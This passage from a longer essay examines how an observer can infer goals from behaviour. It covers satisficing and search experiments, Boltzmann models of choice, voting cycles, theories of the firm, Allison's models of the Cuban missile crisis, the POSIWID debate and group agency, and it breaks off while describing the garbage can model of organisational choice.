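This seller would presumably rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but he may never get to compare the two. Buyers often turn up one after another, and he has to answer each before the next arrives. Looking for something satisfactory can also save a lot of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could go about $10^{24}$ different ways. By looking for a clearly winning position rather than the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two positions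 he tried.

A searcher's aspiration level rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she has trouble finding them, so if she is disappointed she eventually settles for something. She may instead keep her standard and look for more options, which Simon considered the more persistent response.

People can have several aspiration levels at once. Suppose a job-seeker wants at least $40,000 a year and a commute of at most 30 minutes. She refuses a job that pays $80,000 with a 35-minute commute, then accepts one that pays $45,000 with a 25-minute commute. An observer who assumed that she adds up the merits of each job would conclude that saving ten minutes of commuting matters more to her than $35,000 a year. But she never weighed pay against commuting time, and she may have no rate at which she would trade them.

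Simon later named two ways of judging a choice in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. A choice is *substantively* rational if it is the right one given the chooser's goal and circumstances. For example, the problem of finding the cheapest diet with enough of every nutrient has a correct solution, regardless of how anyone looks for it. A choice is *procedurally* rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, whether or not it is the best. A substantively rational agent's behaviour depends only on its goal and circumstances, so an observer who knows the circumstances can try to infer the goal. If the agent is only procedurally rational, the observer also has to know how it deliberates.

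### How a ranking comes out backwards

Suppose options a, b and c are worth 6, 8 and 9 to a shopper whose aspiration level is 5. She takes a if she looks at them in the order a, b, c, and takes c if she looks in the reverse order, even though her goal and aspiration level are the same both times.

Now suppose she always looks in the order a, b, c, perhaps because the shop shelves them that way. If nothing is good enough, she goes back for the best option she has seen. The table shows what she takes from each menu at three aspiration levels.

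| Aspiration level | From a and b | From a and c | From b and c | From all three | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | a | b | a | a, b, c |
| 7 | b | c | b | b | b, c, a |
| 8.5 | b | c | c | c | c, b, a |

With a level of 5, her choices from every menu fit a maximiser who ranks a over b over c, the reverse of her true ranking. They also pass the economists' consistency tests for maximising, so an observer couldn't tell from the choices that the inferred ranking is wrong. With a level of 8.5, her choices give the true ranking. Whatever her level, the inferred ranking puts the options that meet it first, in the order she looks at them, followed by the rest in their true order. An observer can therefore learn more of her true ranking when her level is higher, because fewer options meet it.

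If her search order can vary from menu to menu, her choices reveal even less. With a level of 5 she takes whatever she sees first, so we can explain any set of choices by assuming a suitable search order for each menu. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, point out that satisficing has testable consequences for choices only if the search order is fixed. Even then, a satisficer's choices can be identical to a maximiser's, as in the table.

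### What an observer can safely conclude

Suppose the shopper takes b from all three options, and we know that at least one of them was good enough for her. What else we can conclude depends on what we know about her search:

| What the observer knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| She looks in the order a, b, c, and her level is 7 | b is worth at least 7 and a is worth less, so she prefers b to a |
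| She looks in the order a, b, c, and her level is fixed but unknown | She prefers b to a |
| Her level is 7, but her search order is unknown | b is worth at least 7 |
| Neither her level nor her search order | b met some standard |

We learn nothing about c from any of the rows. As long as her level stays fixed, her choice is at least as good as everything she looked at, but we can't tell how it compares with options she never reached. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) makes the same point about incomplete search in general, that someone may choose the worse of two options only because they didn't know about the better one.

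A satisficer's standard for what is good enough can change during a search, which can mislead even an observer who watches the whole search. Suppose a house seller refuses $16,000 in the first week because he hopes for more, then accepts $10,000 in the third because his hopes have fallen and the better offer is gone. The observer could wrongly infer that he prefers less money.

Still, seeing the search helps a great deal. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) derives two predictions for an observer who knows what someone looked at and when. A satisficer should choose the last option she looked at, unless she looked at all of them. Her chance of stopping should also rise with the value of the best option she has found so far.

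An observer who controls the order of the options can learn something from a satisficer's choices without seeing her search. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) treat a menu as a list rather than as the unordered set of standard theory. They give two axioms, similar to the classical ones, that hold exactly when someone always chooses either the first or the last of the best items on a list, according to some ranking that allows ties. A satisficer with a fixed level takes the first option that meets it, so she fits this description if we treat all the options that meet her level as tied for best.

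We can therefore look for ties by reversing the list. If she takes a from the list "a, b" and b from the list "b, a", both are probably good enough. If she takes b both times, she prefers b. With a level of 5, all three options in the example would appear tied. She would accept any of them, but the test would not show that c would serve her better than a.

Order effects like these may be hard to avoid for anyone who wants to save mental effort. Salant later modelled choosers as simple machines and measured the complexity of a choice rule by the number of internal states the machine needs. Every rule simpler than maximising was sensitive to how the options are presented. The rules with the best trade-off between simplicity and results were forms of satisficing that favour items near the beginning or end of a list.

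### Watching people search

To test whether people satisfice, Caplin, Dean and Martin used options whose values they knew but the participants had to work out. Each option was an amount of money written as arithmetic in words, such as "nine minus two plus four minus six", which is worth $5. The lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option had either three or seven additions and subtractions. Most options were worth only a few dollars, but a few were worth much more.

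In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time, at an average cost of $3.12 per round. The failure rate was 7% when the options were ten short sums and 65% when they were forty long ones.

These failures could come from stopping early or from bad arithmetic. To distinguish the two, the researchers gave 76 students a second version, with 1,066 lists and two minutes for each. Students could change their selection as often as they liked, and their pay depended on what they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. This gave them a reason to always keep the best option they had found so far selected, and the researchers could track how that selection changed.

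If students were evaluating options one at a time, each change should have been to an option of higher value. Almost 70% of the students switched to a higher-value option in more than 90% of their changes. Caplin and colleagues also compared each student with simulated students who switched at random, and 68 of the 76 students were more consistent than at least 95% of their simulated counterparts. For every combination of list length and difficulty, the researchers also found a value that worked like an aspiration level. Most students stopped early if they had found an option worth more than this value, and otherwise kept looking.

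Provisional choices show more of a person's ranking than the final choice does. If a student switches from an option worth $4 to one worth $9 and stops there, we learn that she prefers the second, even if she never saw one worth $20. Search order also affected the results, since some students read down from the top of the screen and did badly when the good options were at the bottom.

The researchers also tested the alternative explanation that students looked at every option but made arithmetic errors. This model fit the data only with implausibly large errors, and even then it predicted that students would do better on long, difficult lists than they did. It also couldn't explain why students so rarely switched to a worse option.

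*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose between items with limited time. Participants were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and they looked more often at certain parts of the display. Their rule for when to stop looking had features of both satisficing and optimal search, so the two may be less distinct in practice than in theory.

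### Is it maximising after all?

Many economists would still prefer to treat the shopper as a maximiser. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions don't have to be realistic, as long as its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. On this view, it doesn't matter whether she calculates anything if she behaves *as if* she were maximising.

This argument is good when the predictions hold up, but the shopper with an aspiration level of 5 shows how they can fail. The theory that she maximises and ranks a over b over c will predict her choices perfectly until the shop rearranges its shelves. A friend who used the theory to choose for her would bring her a, the worst of the three.

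A better defence is that satisficing is maximising once we count the cost of searching. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, mention this as one possible reason why economists were slow to take up Simon's ideas. If looking at another option takes effort worth $k$, a maximiser should stop when she expects to gain less than $k$ from another look. If she can go back to earlier options, she should therefore accept anything above the value $u$ at which

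$$\mathbb{E}[\max(x - u,\, 0)] = k$$

where $x$ is the value of the next option. In the students' experiment, the values followed roughly an exponential distribution with a mean of $4, which gives $u = 4\ln(4/k)$. A student for whom each look costs 50 cents should stop at the first option worth more than about $8.30. From this alone, we can't tell her from a satisficer who chose $8.30 as a rule of thumb.

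Simon knew this, and the appendix to his 1955 paper works out the best acceptance price for the house seller. It equals what the seller can expect to get if he refuses today's offer and chooses well afterwards. Suppose he has three weeks, and each week brings one offer of $10,000, $16,000 or $19,000 with equal probability:

1. In the third week he has to take whatever he gets, which is $15,000 on average.
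2. In the second week he should therefore accept anything above $15,000. If he reaches that week, he can expect (15,000 + 16,000 + 19,000) / 3, or about $16,700.
3. In the first week he should accept only offers above $16,700.

He will refuse $16,000 in the first week, accept it in the second, and take even $10,000 in the third. He is maximising, although he looks like a satisficer who lowers his standards when disappointed.

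Simon replied that a real seller rarely knows enough to do this, because he would need to know the probability of every offer in every later week. Without that, he will start with a high price, see what offers come in and adjust. Simon agreed that if we could measure both payoffs and search costs, we could say how persistent an agent ought to be. But the agent generally doesn't know these costs, and how it should behave given what it does know is a separate question.

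Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, add the economist John Conlisk's objection that if thinking takes effort, so does working out how much thinking to do, and so on without end. They also argue that the two sides are often talking about different situations. Under *risk*, the agent knows all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so it can calculate the best choice, and satisficing may be a mistake. Under *uncertainty*, nobody can list everything that might happen, even for something as ordinary as a picnic. In chess, the rules are known, but there are too many possible games to search. In the last two cases, the agent can't work out the best choice, and a simple rule may do better than an elaborate calculation that relies on bad estimates.

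The review's best example is the online market for used cars. A standard economic model in which sellers maximise fits the average and spread of prices well. But nearly all the dealers in the study followed a simpler procedure. They started with a high price, kept it for a fixed time, then lowered it, usually by a set amount, and repeated this until the car sold. This explains why two nearly identical cars at the same dealership can have different prices if one has been there longer. The maximising model is good enough for predicting the average price, but someone who uses it to work out what a particular dealer is trying to do could mistake a routine price cut for news about the car.

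The students' experiment also allows a more direct test, because the formula for $u$ doesn't include the number of options. A maximiser should therefore have the same standard for a long list as for a short one. But with short sums, the students' estimated standard rose from about $9.50 for ten options to about $15.50 for forty. Leaving aside the random payment time, a maximiser would behave like this only if looking at each option cost her about 37 cents on the short list and 8 cents on the long one.

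Because the payment time is random, later discoveries are less likely to count, so a maximiser should lower her standard as the round goes on. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. They did find some evidence that standards were lower overall than in the ordinary version, as the theory of optimal search predicts. The students seem to have adjusted to their situation, but less precisely than maximising would require.

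### Is satisficing a kind of noise?

If satisficing isn't maximising, perhaps an observer can treat it as maximising with errors. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper on how robots can learn what people want, argue that satisficing and Boltzmann choice are equivalent. They describe a satisficer as someone whose average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount $\varepsilon$:

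$$\mathbb{E}[r(c)] = \max_c r(c) - \varepsilon$$

They then take the most random pattern of choices with this average. This pattern follows the Boltzmann formula, as in MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Each $\varepsilon$ corresponds to one value of $\beta$, and a larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$.

The derivation is correct, but the equation limits only her average reward, while Simon's aspiration level applies to each choice. The equation also leaves out the search order. The table shows what happens to the shopper with a level of 5 when we change nothing except the order:

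| Search order | What she takes | Average reward | $\varepsilon$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always c, b, a | c | 9 | 0 | $+\infty$ |
| Random | Each option a third of the time | 7.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Always a, b, c | a | 6 | 3 | $-\infty$ |

She has the same goal and the same standard in every row, but under the Boltzmann formula she counts as perfectly rational in the first, entirely random in the second, and determined to get the worst in the third. As the previous section showed, an observer who knows the whole policy can usually still infer the goal after assuming the wrong size for $\beta$, but not after assuming the wrong sign. An observer who assumed a positive $\beta$ in the third row would infer that she likes *a* best.

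The two models still differ if the satisficer searches in random order. If her level is 7, she takes b half the time, c half the time and never a. A Boltzmann chooser with the same average reward has $\beta \approx 0.75$, and takes a 7% of the time, b 30% and c 63%. If c became worth 90 instead of 9, a Boltzmann chooser with this $\beta$ would almost always take it, but the satisficer would still take b half the time.

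Boltzmann choice is still a sensible model for an observer who knows roughly how well someone does but not how she searches, which is close to the use Jeon and colleagues recommend. But if the observer can find out the order in which she looks at options, the formula can't use that information. *Search and Satisficing* also gives direct evidence against this kind of model, since it rejected the explanation that people consider every option and make random errors.

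### Learning from people who settle

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) try to learn from satisficers without working out their aspiration levels. (The first author is Rushit Shah, not the Rohin Shah of earlier sections.) They train programs on demonstrations that were merely acceptable to the people who gave them. A novice landing a simulated spacecraft, for example, may be content with a slow, jerky landing as long as he doesn't crash. If we assume he was doing his best, we may wrongly conclude that he likes jerky landings.

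The method uses a list of costs, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. Suppose the novice accepts a landing if some weighted sum of these costs is below a threshold. We don't know the weights or the threshold, but we know that his own landing was acceptable. A landing that is lower on every cost must then be acceptable too, whatever the weights, if none is negative. Training therefore penalises the program for each cost on which it doesn't beat the demonstration by a margin.

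In a test, human players' demonstration landings scored 173 on average and the program's scored 193, while five versions of existing methods all had negative averages. However, only one of the new method's five versions beat the players. The method also doesn't infer what the players wanted. Its guarantee depends on knowing which features people want less of, and would fail for someone who enjoyed one of them.

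Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study what a satisficer does when nothing is good enough. Their agent chooses repeatedly among several options and learns from the results. Each time, it takes the option with the highest value of

$$I_i = \rho_i(\bar{r}_i - S)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past choices that went to option $i$, $\bar{r}_i$ is the average reward from it and $S$ is the aspiration level. If an option exceeds the level, choosing it often increases its score, so the agent tends to stick with it. If every option falls short, choosing one often makes its score worse, so the agent keeps returning to those it has tried less.

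Suppose café A serves a good meal 60% of the time and café B 40%. If the agent's level is 50%, it settles on A. If its level is 30%, both cafés meet it, and the agent may settle on B if its first few meals there are good. If its level is 80%, it never settles. A falls short by 0.2 and B by 0.4, so the agent's scores for them balance when it goes to A twice as often as to B. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choice would explain this two-to-one split with $\beta \approx 3.5$ and take the visits to B for mistakes. If the agent's level rose to 100%, the split would become three to two, and the observer would take the agent's greater ambition for carelessness.

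The agent may also return to an option that it seemed to have given up on. Adding $S$ to every score doesn't change which is highest, and gives

$$q_i = (1 - \rho_i)S + \rho_i \bar{r}_i$$

We can read $q_i$ as the agent's estimate of how good an option is, with the aspiration level $S$ as its starting guess. When the agent stops choosing an option, $\rho_i$ shrinks and the estimate drifts back towards $S$. If nothing else meets that level, the abandoned option will eventually look attractive again. An observer might think the agent had forgotten its bad experiences or changed its tastes, although neither has happened. Shinriki and colleagues suggest looking for this effect in animals, but their evidence comes from simulations.

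An observer could distinguish dissatisfaction from carelessness by adding a third café that serves a good meal 90% of the time. Once the satisficer with an aspiration level of 80% had learned how good the new café was, it would normally go there every time. A Boltzmann chooser with $\beta \approx 3.5$ would still go to one of the other two about a third of the time.

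## Does an organisation's behaviour reveal a goal of the organisation?

A satisficer has a goal, even if her choices give a poor picture of it. A committee can choose just as regularly without having one. Suppose three partners who run a café have to pick one of three projects, A, B or C:

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
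| Cleo | C | A | B |

If they vote between A and B, A wins because Ana and Cleo prefer it. B beats C with the votes of Ana and Ben, and C beats A with those of Ben and Cleo. Each project loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no favourite. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

Now suppose the partners vote on two of the projects first, then put the winner against the third.

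| First round | Second round | Winner | Ranking that fits both votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C | C, A, B |
| B beats C | A beats B | A | A, B, C |
| C beats A | B beats C | B | B, C, A |

The project held back to the second round always wins. If the partners always use the first agenda, an observer will infer that they rank C above A above B. This ranking is consistent and matches Cleo's, so the observer may even conclude that Cleo is in charge. With a different agenda, Ana or Ben would seem to be in charge. A vote between B and C would reveal the mistake, but the first agenda never includes one.

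The partners' individual votes can mislead an observer too. If Ana looks ahead under the first agenda, she will see that A would lose to C in the second round. She may therefore vote for B in the first round, although she prefers A, and B will go on to beat C.

Not every group has this problem. If the partners were choosing a budget and each preferred amounts closer to their own favourite, the middle partner's favourite would beat every other amount, whatever the agenda. But an observer who sees one vote at a time can't tell whether a group has the problem.

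### Goals as limits on what is acceptable

In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Herbert Simon asked what it means for an organisation to have a goal when its members want different things. He suggested thinking of the goal as the whole set of constraints that a decision has to satisfy.

Suppose a bus company needs a timetable that costs at most £10 million a year, provides a bus at least every 15 minutes and gives no driver a shift longer than nine hours. We could call frequent buses the goal and the other two requirements constraints, or call low cost the goal and frequency a constraint. Simon thought the choice was largely a matter of convenience, since a timetable that fails any of the three requirements is unacceptable.

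The requirements may still have different roles in the search. Simon distinguished between using a requirement to come up with options and using it only to check them. One planner may run as many buses as £10 million allows, while another looks for the cheapest timetable with a bus every 15 minutes. Both timetables are acceptable, but the first only just stays within the budget and the second only just meets the 15-minute requirement. If the buses run every ten minutes and the company spends the full £10 million, somebody was probably trying to make the service frequent.

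Simon also separated an organisation's goals from its members' motives. A driver may work for the wages and a manager for promotion, but most of what they do at work follows from the roles they have accepted. Many employees of a business never consider its profits, even though it would close if it made none. So we can't find the organisation's goal by adding up what its members want. On Simon's account, its decisions should vary a good deal within its constraints but seldom break them, and there may be no single quantity that it always maximises.

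### How a firm lives with conflicting targets

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who bargain over what it should do. The bargaining produces targets for production, stock, sales, market share and profit. Each target is an aspiration level, like a satisficer's standard for what is good enough, and the targets may conflict.

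For example, a furniture maker's sales department may want full warehouses so it can deliver quickly, while its finance department wants low stock because stock ties up money. The table shows how the main parts of the theory apply to this firm.

| Part of the theory | What happens in the firm | Pattern of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Sales and finance bargain over stock | Policy changes when one side gains power, even if the market hasn't changed |
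| Targets as aspiration levels | The firm aims to deliver 95% of orders on time | It makes little effort to improve once it reaches 95% |
| Quasi-resolution of conflict | Each department pursues its own target, and nobody settles how to trade one off against another | Each department's decisions make sense alone but don't fit together |
| Sequential attention to goals | Managers deal with late deliveries in spring and storage costs in autumn | Stock rises, falls and rises again |
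| Search prompted by problems | Managers look for new methods after missing a target, and start close to what they already do | Long periods without change, followed by small local changes |

The firm's targets could have stayed the same all year while its managers attended to a different one each season. If we saw only the stock levels, we might think the targets kept changing.

The targets also move. Cyert and March proposed that a firm sets each new target by averaging three numbers:

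$$G_t = a_1 G_{t-1} + a_2 E_{t-1} + a_3 C_{t-1}$$

Here $G_{t-1}$ is the last target, $E_{t-1}$ is the firm's last result, $C_{t-1}$ is the last result of comparable firms, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the furniture maker aimed to sell 100 tables, sold 80, and saw its rivals sell 85. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its next target is 91. Sales of 95 would now satisfy the managers, but the same figure a year earlier would have led them to look for a remedy. An observer who doesn't know the firm's history can't tell which response to expect.

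Cyert and March also tested how well simple rules could predict a firm's behaviour. A department store they studied priced ordinary goods by dividing the cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $6 would sell for $9.95. This rule predicted about 95% of a sample of nearly 200 prices to the penny. It may well have been profitable, but an observer could use it to predict prices without knowing whether the managers wanted high profits, growth or an easy life.

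Many economists saw little need for this much detail. Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture that Edward Mason doubted earlier research of this kind was much better for economic analysis than the old picture of a firm as a single entrepreneur. As with the used-car dealers in the previous section, the simpler picture may be enough to predict average prices, but not to work out what a particular firm is trying to do.

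### Three explanations of the missiles in Cuba

Foreign-policy analysts face the same choice when they explain what governments do. Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) compares three kinds of explanation using the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba.

Allison's analogy is a chess game that we watch on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. At first we would assume that each side has one player, who is trying to win. After several games, we might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations controls the black pieces, and that each organisation moves its own pieces by a fixed routine. Or several people with different aims might be bargaining over every move. For example, if a move loses Black a knight for no apparent gain but makes a rook the main guardian of its side of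 the board, perhaps one of those people wanted a bigger role for the rook.

The *rational actor* model treats a nation as a single player. Analysts who use it assume, much as economists do about shoppers, that if a nation did something, it must have had a goal for which that action was the best means. In 1969, for instance, US Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird inferred from the Soviet Union's 200 large SS-9 missiles that it was trying to acquire the ability to strike first in a nuclear war.

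In Cuba, the Soviet Union installed medium-range missiles and, at the same time, intermediate-range missiles that were more expensive and easier to see. This fact shows how the three models differ.

- *Rational actor*: Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush argued that a smaller number of medium-range missiles would have been enough to defend Cuba. They concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons.
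- *Organisational routine*: The forces that built the bases had standard equipment and procedures, and they laid out the Cuban sites in their usual pattern. The mix of missiles could have been a standard package rather than something the leaders chose for this purpose.
- *Internal bargaining*: Some leaders may have cared most about defending Cuba, others about the nuclear balance or American prestige. They could have agreed on the deployment for different reasons, with the more expensive missiles as part of the deal.

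Horelick and Rush inferred the goal from the details of the deployment. Those details are much weaker evidence of what the Soviet Union as a whole was trying to achieve if routine or bargaining produced them. We could look for further evidence to decide between the models. Routine would explain why sites built for quite different purposes had the same layout, while bargaining would explain a change of policy after one group of leaders lost influence.

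### Was the rational actor too simple?

Allison's comparison may rely on too simple a version of the rational actor. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object that his version usually has one goal, makes one decision at one moment, knows what will happen, and doesn't think carefully about how an opponent will respond. A rational government can pursue several goals at once, so even if the deployment wasn't the best way to defend Cuba, defending Cuba may have been one of the reasons for it. A rational government may also accept a worse outcome now for a later benefit, as when President Kennedy considered how his response would affect America's reputation for firmness.

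Leaving out opponents matters most for inferring goals, because the outcome depends on the choices of more than one government. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, for example, two governments may each be better off building weapons whatever the other does. Both therefore build them, though both would prefer that neither did. We would be wrong to infer from their behaviour that either government wanted an arms race.

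Even a government's own actions can tell us more about its opponent's goals than about its own. In one of Bendor and Hammond's examples, the United States can inspect Cuba intensively or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or not. These are the payoffs to the United States:

| | Missiles | No missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

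The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if the inspection will be casual. No pair of definite choices is stable, because one side would always want to change its choice. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with the right probabilities. If the Soviet Union installs missiles with probability $p$, the United States is willing to vary its inspections only if both kinds have the same average payoff:

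$$p - (1-p) = -p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{so } p = 0.6$$

This calculation uses none of the Soviet Union's own payoffs. If the Soviet Union came to value undetected missiles more, it would still install missiles 60% of the time in equilibrium, but the United States would inspect intensively more often. An observer who treated the 60% as the noisy choice of an agent acting alone would conclude that the Soviet Union slightly preferred installing missiles, and would miss any change in how much it valued them.

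Bendor and Hammond conclude that the Cuban case doesn't show we should stop treating states as unitary rational actors, because Allison tested such a weak version of the idea. This is a good objection, but a stronger version is harder to test, because we can make almost any deployment look rational if we can choose the government's goals, patience, attitude to risk and beliefs about its rivals.

We can still run some tests for a unitary rational actor. Bendor and Hammond point out that such an actor must have transitive preferences, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. The café partners would fail this test if we saw all three of their votes. Their failure would show a lack of unity rather than irrationality, since each partner's own ranking is consistent. We should also be careful about inferring conflicting goals from poor coordination, because Bendor and Hammond note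 that officials who share a goal can still fail to coordinate, especially if each sees a different part of the situation.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The British management consultant Stafford Beer had a maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He wanted observers to set aside what people say an organisation is for and, as quoted in Quality Digest, "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Beer added that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

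Some of Beer's examples were deliberately absurd. He had to take a small train in Wales that was noisy with tourists and had no smoking carriage, and he concluded that its purpose was to stop him working or smoking. He thought such cases supported the idea that observers assign purposes to systems.

The blogger nelhage (2025) points out that people use the maxim in two ways. Some use it as a reminder to study what a system actually does. For example, an engineer looking for a fault should check whether a program records each message rather than assume that it does. Others use it to infer hidden motives, so if a system keeps doing harm, they suspect that its designers or operators intend the harm. The blogger argues that the first use is close to a truism, and that the second is a heuristic that we have to weigh against other evidence.

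Scott Alexander objected in 2025 that the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID), taken literally, would count failures and side effects as purposes. The purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would be to cure two-thirds of them, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), Alexander replies to people who defended the maxim, and tests proposed purposes by what they predict.

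If the hospital's cure rate were about to rise from 66% to 70%, the hospital would welcome the rise, and would probably adopt any cheap treatment that raised the rate further. If its purpose were to cure 66% of patients, it would instead try to bring the rate back down, perhaps, as Alexander suggests, by getting a good doctor to start drinking again. Iran's intelligence agency has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli spies out of the country's nuclear programme. If we assume that it is trying to keep them out, we can predict that it will question security staff and intercept messages. We would have no reason to expect either if we decided from its failures that it doesn't have that goal.

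Side effects need a different test. Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of the maxim's defenders, suggested asking whether the system would gladly switch to a method that produced the same good results without the bad ones. New York would presumably accept equally good buses that emitted no carbon dioxide, so the emissions are a side effect. Sargeant's test resembles Ward and colleagues' test for what an agent intends.

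Alexander liked this test but saw a problem with applying it to organisations. Suppose a charity could help just as many people without paying its chief executive. The board, staff and donors might welcome the change, but the chief executive might oppose it. If the charity's actions come from compromises between these people, we can't say what it would do until we know who would win the argument. Applying the test to a charity, unlike applying it to a single person, therefore requires knowing how it makes decisions.

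In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Aashish Reddy replies that individuals have goals, while systems have purposes. An organisation's founders, leaders and staff often want different things, so there is no obvious reason to equate its purpose with what any of them wants. We can say that a bird's wings are for flying, even though nobody designed them. Reddy accepts that the maxim works badly for hospitals and armies, which may fail because curing cancer and winning wars are hard. He thinks it works better when an organisation's structure produces the result. If a civil service rewards caution, we should expect it to be slow, even if its leaders sincerely want rapid change.

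Alexander thinks "purpose" and "goal" mean the same thing, and would say that bad incentives prevent the civil service from reaching its goal. The two agree about most of the facts. But if a goal is something an agent acts to bring about, slowness alone doesn't show that the civil service has the goal of being slow. Resistance to attempts to speed it up would be better evidence, for instance if reformers removed one form and officials introduced another that took just as long. Dan Davies, in an interview for New Books Network about his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, says that a system isn't conscious but has "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". Such patterns are part of the system's policy, but they aren't necessarily organised around a goal.

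The most popular version of the maxim among Alexander's commenters was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, perhaps it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees that we should consider this, but persistent failure has other causes. He attributes high house prices partly to residents who want quiet suburbs, environmentalists who want to protect empty land, and campaigners who want to keep richer people from moving into poor areas. Some homeowners do want prices to rise, but most of these groups would help keep prices high even if they wanted cheaper homes.

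We can also infer a false goal by treating several organisations as one. Alexander describes some groups in San Francisco that build shelters for homeless people, and others that try to stop the police forcing people into them. Each group does what it says it does, but their efforts partly cancel out. If we treated them as a single system, we might conclude that its purpose was to preserve homelessness, which none of the groups wants.

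### Groups with goals of their own

Most of the organisations discussed so far seem to have goals that they lack. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups do have goals, and that these are not simply the sum of what their members want. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant should have a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

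| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the first trial use inadmissible evidence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did someone force the defendant to confess? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Should there be a retrial? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the judges vote directly on the retrial, they grant it by two votes to one. But a majority rejects each possible ground, so the court has no reason to give for its decision. If the judges instead vote on the grounds and then apply the law, they refuse the retrial, although two of the three think the defendant should have one. A court that has to give consistent reasons must sometimes decide against the view of most of its members.

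The same thing can happen when a group adopts a goal. Suppose the café partners agree to open a second branch if there is enough demand, a bank will lend them the money and they can find a manager. Ana doubts the demand, Ben doubts the loan and Cleo doubts they will find a manager. None of them believes that all three conditions hold, so none would choose to open the branch. But when they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, so the partners set about opening the branch.

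As the philosopher Lars Moen summarises the argument, a group has to form judgements that few or perhaps none of its members hold, so we must attribute those judgements to the group itself. This doesn't require a group mind separate from the members. They carry out all the group's actions, and their votes and procedure explain how its goal arose. But according to the argument, we would fail to understand what the members do together if we looked only at what each of them wanted.

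Members may vote insincerely, however. Judge A wants a retrial, so she could vote that the confession was forced even though she doesn't believe it. That ground would then pass by two votes to one, and the court would grant the retrial. The court's reasons would look consistent, but its published decision might not reveal that two judges had got the result they wanted.

Attributing a goal to the partnership can be useful even if someone who knew every partner's views and the voting procedure could predict the decision to open a branch without doing so. Similarly, it helps to treat a Go program as playing to win even if we could work out its next move from the code. "They are trying to open a second branch" may let us predict hundreds of later decisions, and it is much shorter than an account of every partner's opinions and votes.

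A single decision to open a branch would be weak evidence of such a goal. We should be more confident if the partners went to another bank after the first refused them, turned down a lease that would prevent them from expanding, and cancelled an earlier plan that used up the money they needed. The evidence would be stronger still if they kept working towards the branch after Ana sold her share to someone with different tastes, and if the order in which they discussed things made no difference. Their choice between A, B and C would fail this last test, since they could change the winner by holding back a different project.

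## Can decisions be made without a goal guiding them?

Each of the café partners in the previous section knew what they wanted, even when the partnership had no consistent ranking. In some organisations, the members themselves aren't sure what they want, and different people turn up to each meeting. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) argues that such organisations still make plenty of decisions, but that many of them solve none of the problems people have raised.

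They called these organisations *organised anarchies*. An organised anarchy has vague and inconsistent preferences, its members work by trial and error without understanding why their methods succeed or fail, and its participants keep changing. Universities were the main example, and the model drew heavily on seven studies of them.

### Four separate streams

We usually imagine that someone notices a problem, looks for solutions and picks the best one. Cohen and colleagues instead described four streams that arrive largely independently of each other:

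- *Problems* are anything that people inside or outside the organisation want dealt with, such as pay, status or a crisis in the news.
- *Solutions* are products or ideas that somebody wants to see used. A computer enthusiast, for example, may go looking for a payroll problem that a computer could solve.
- *Participants* come and go, largely because of other demands on their time.
- *Occasions for choice* are moments when the organisation has to decide something, such as whom to hire or how to spend a budget.

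Each occasion for making a decision is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. Its contents depend partly on which other cans are available. A meeting about a car park may turn into an argument about the status of junior staff if no other meeting is due that month.

### How the simulation works

Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a computer program with ten occasions, 20 problems and ten participants. It runs for 20 time steps. One occasion and two problems enter in each of the first ten steps, and an occasion stays open until the participants reach a decision.

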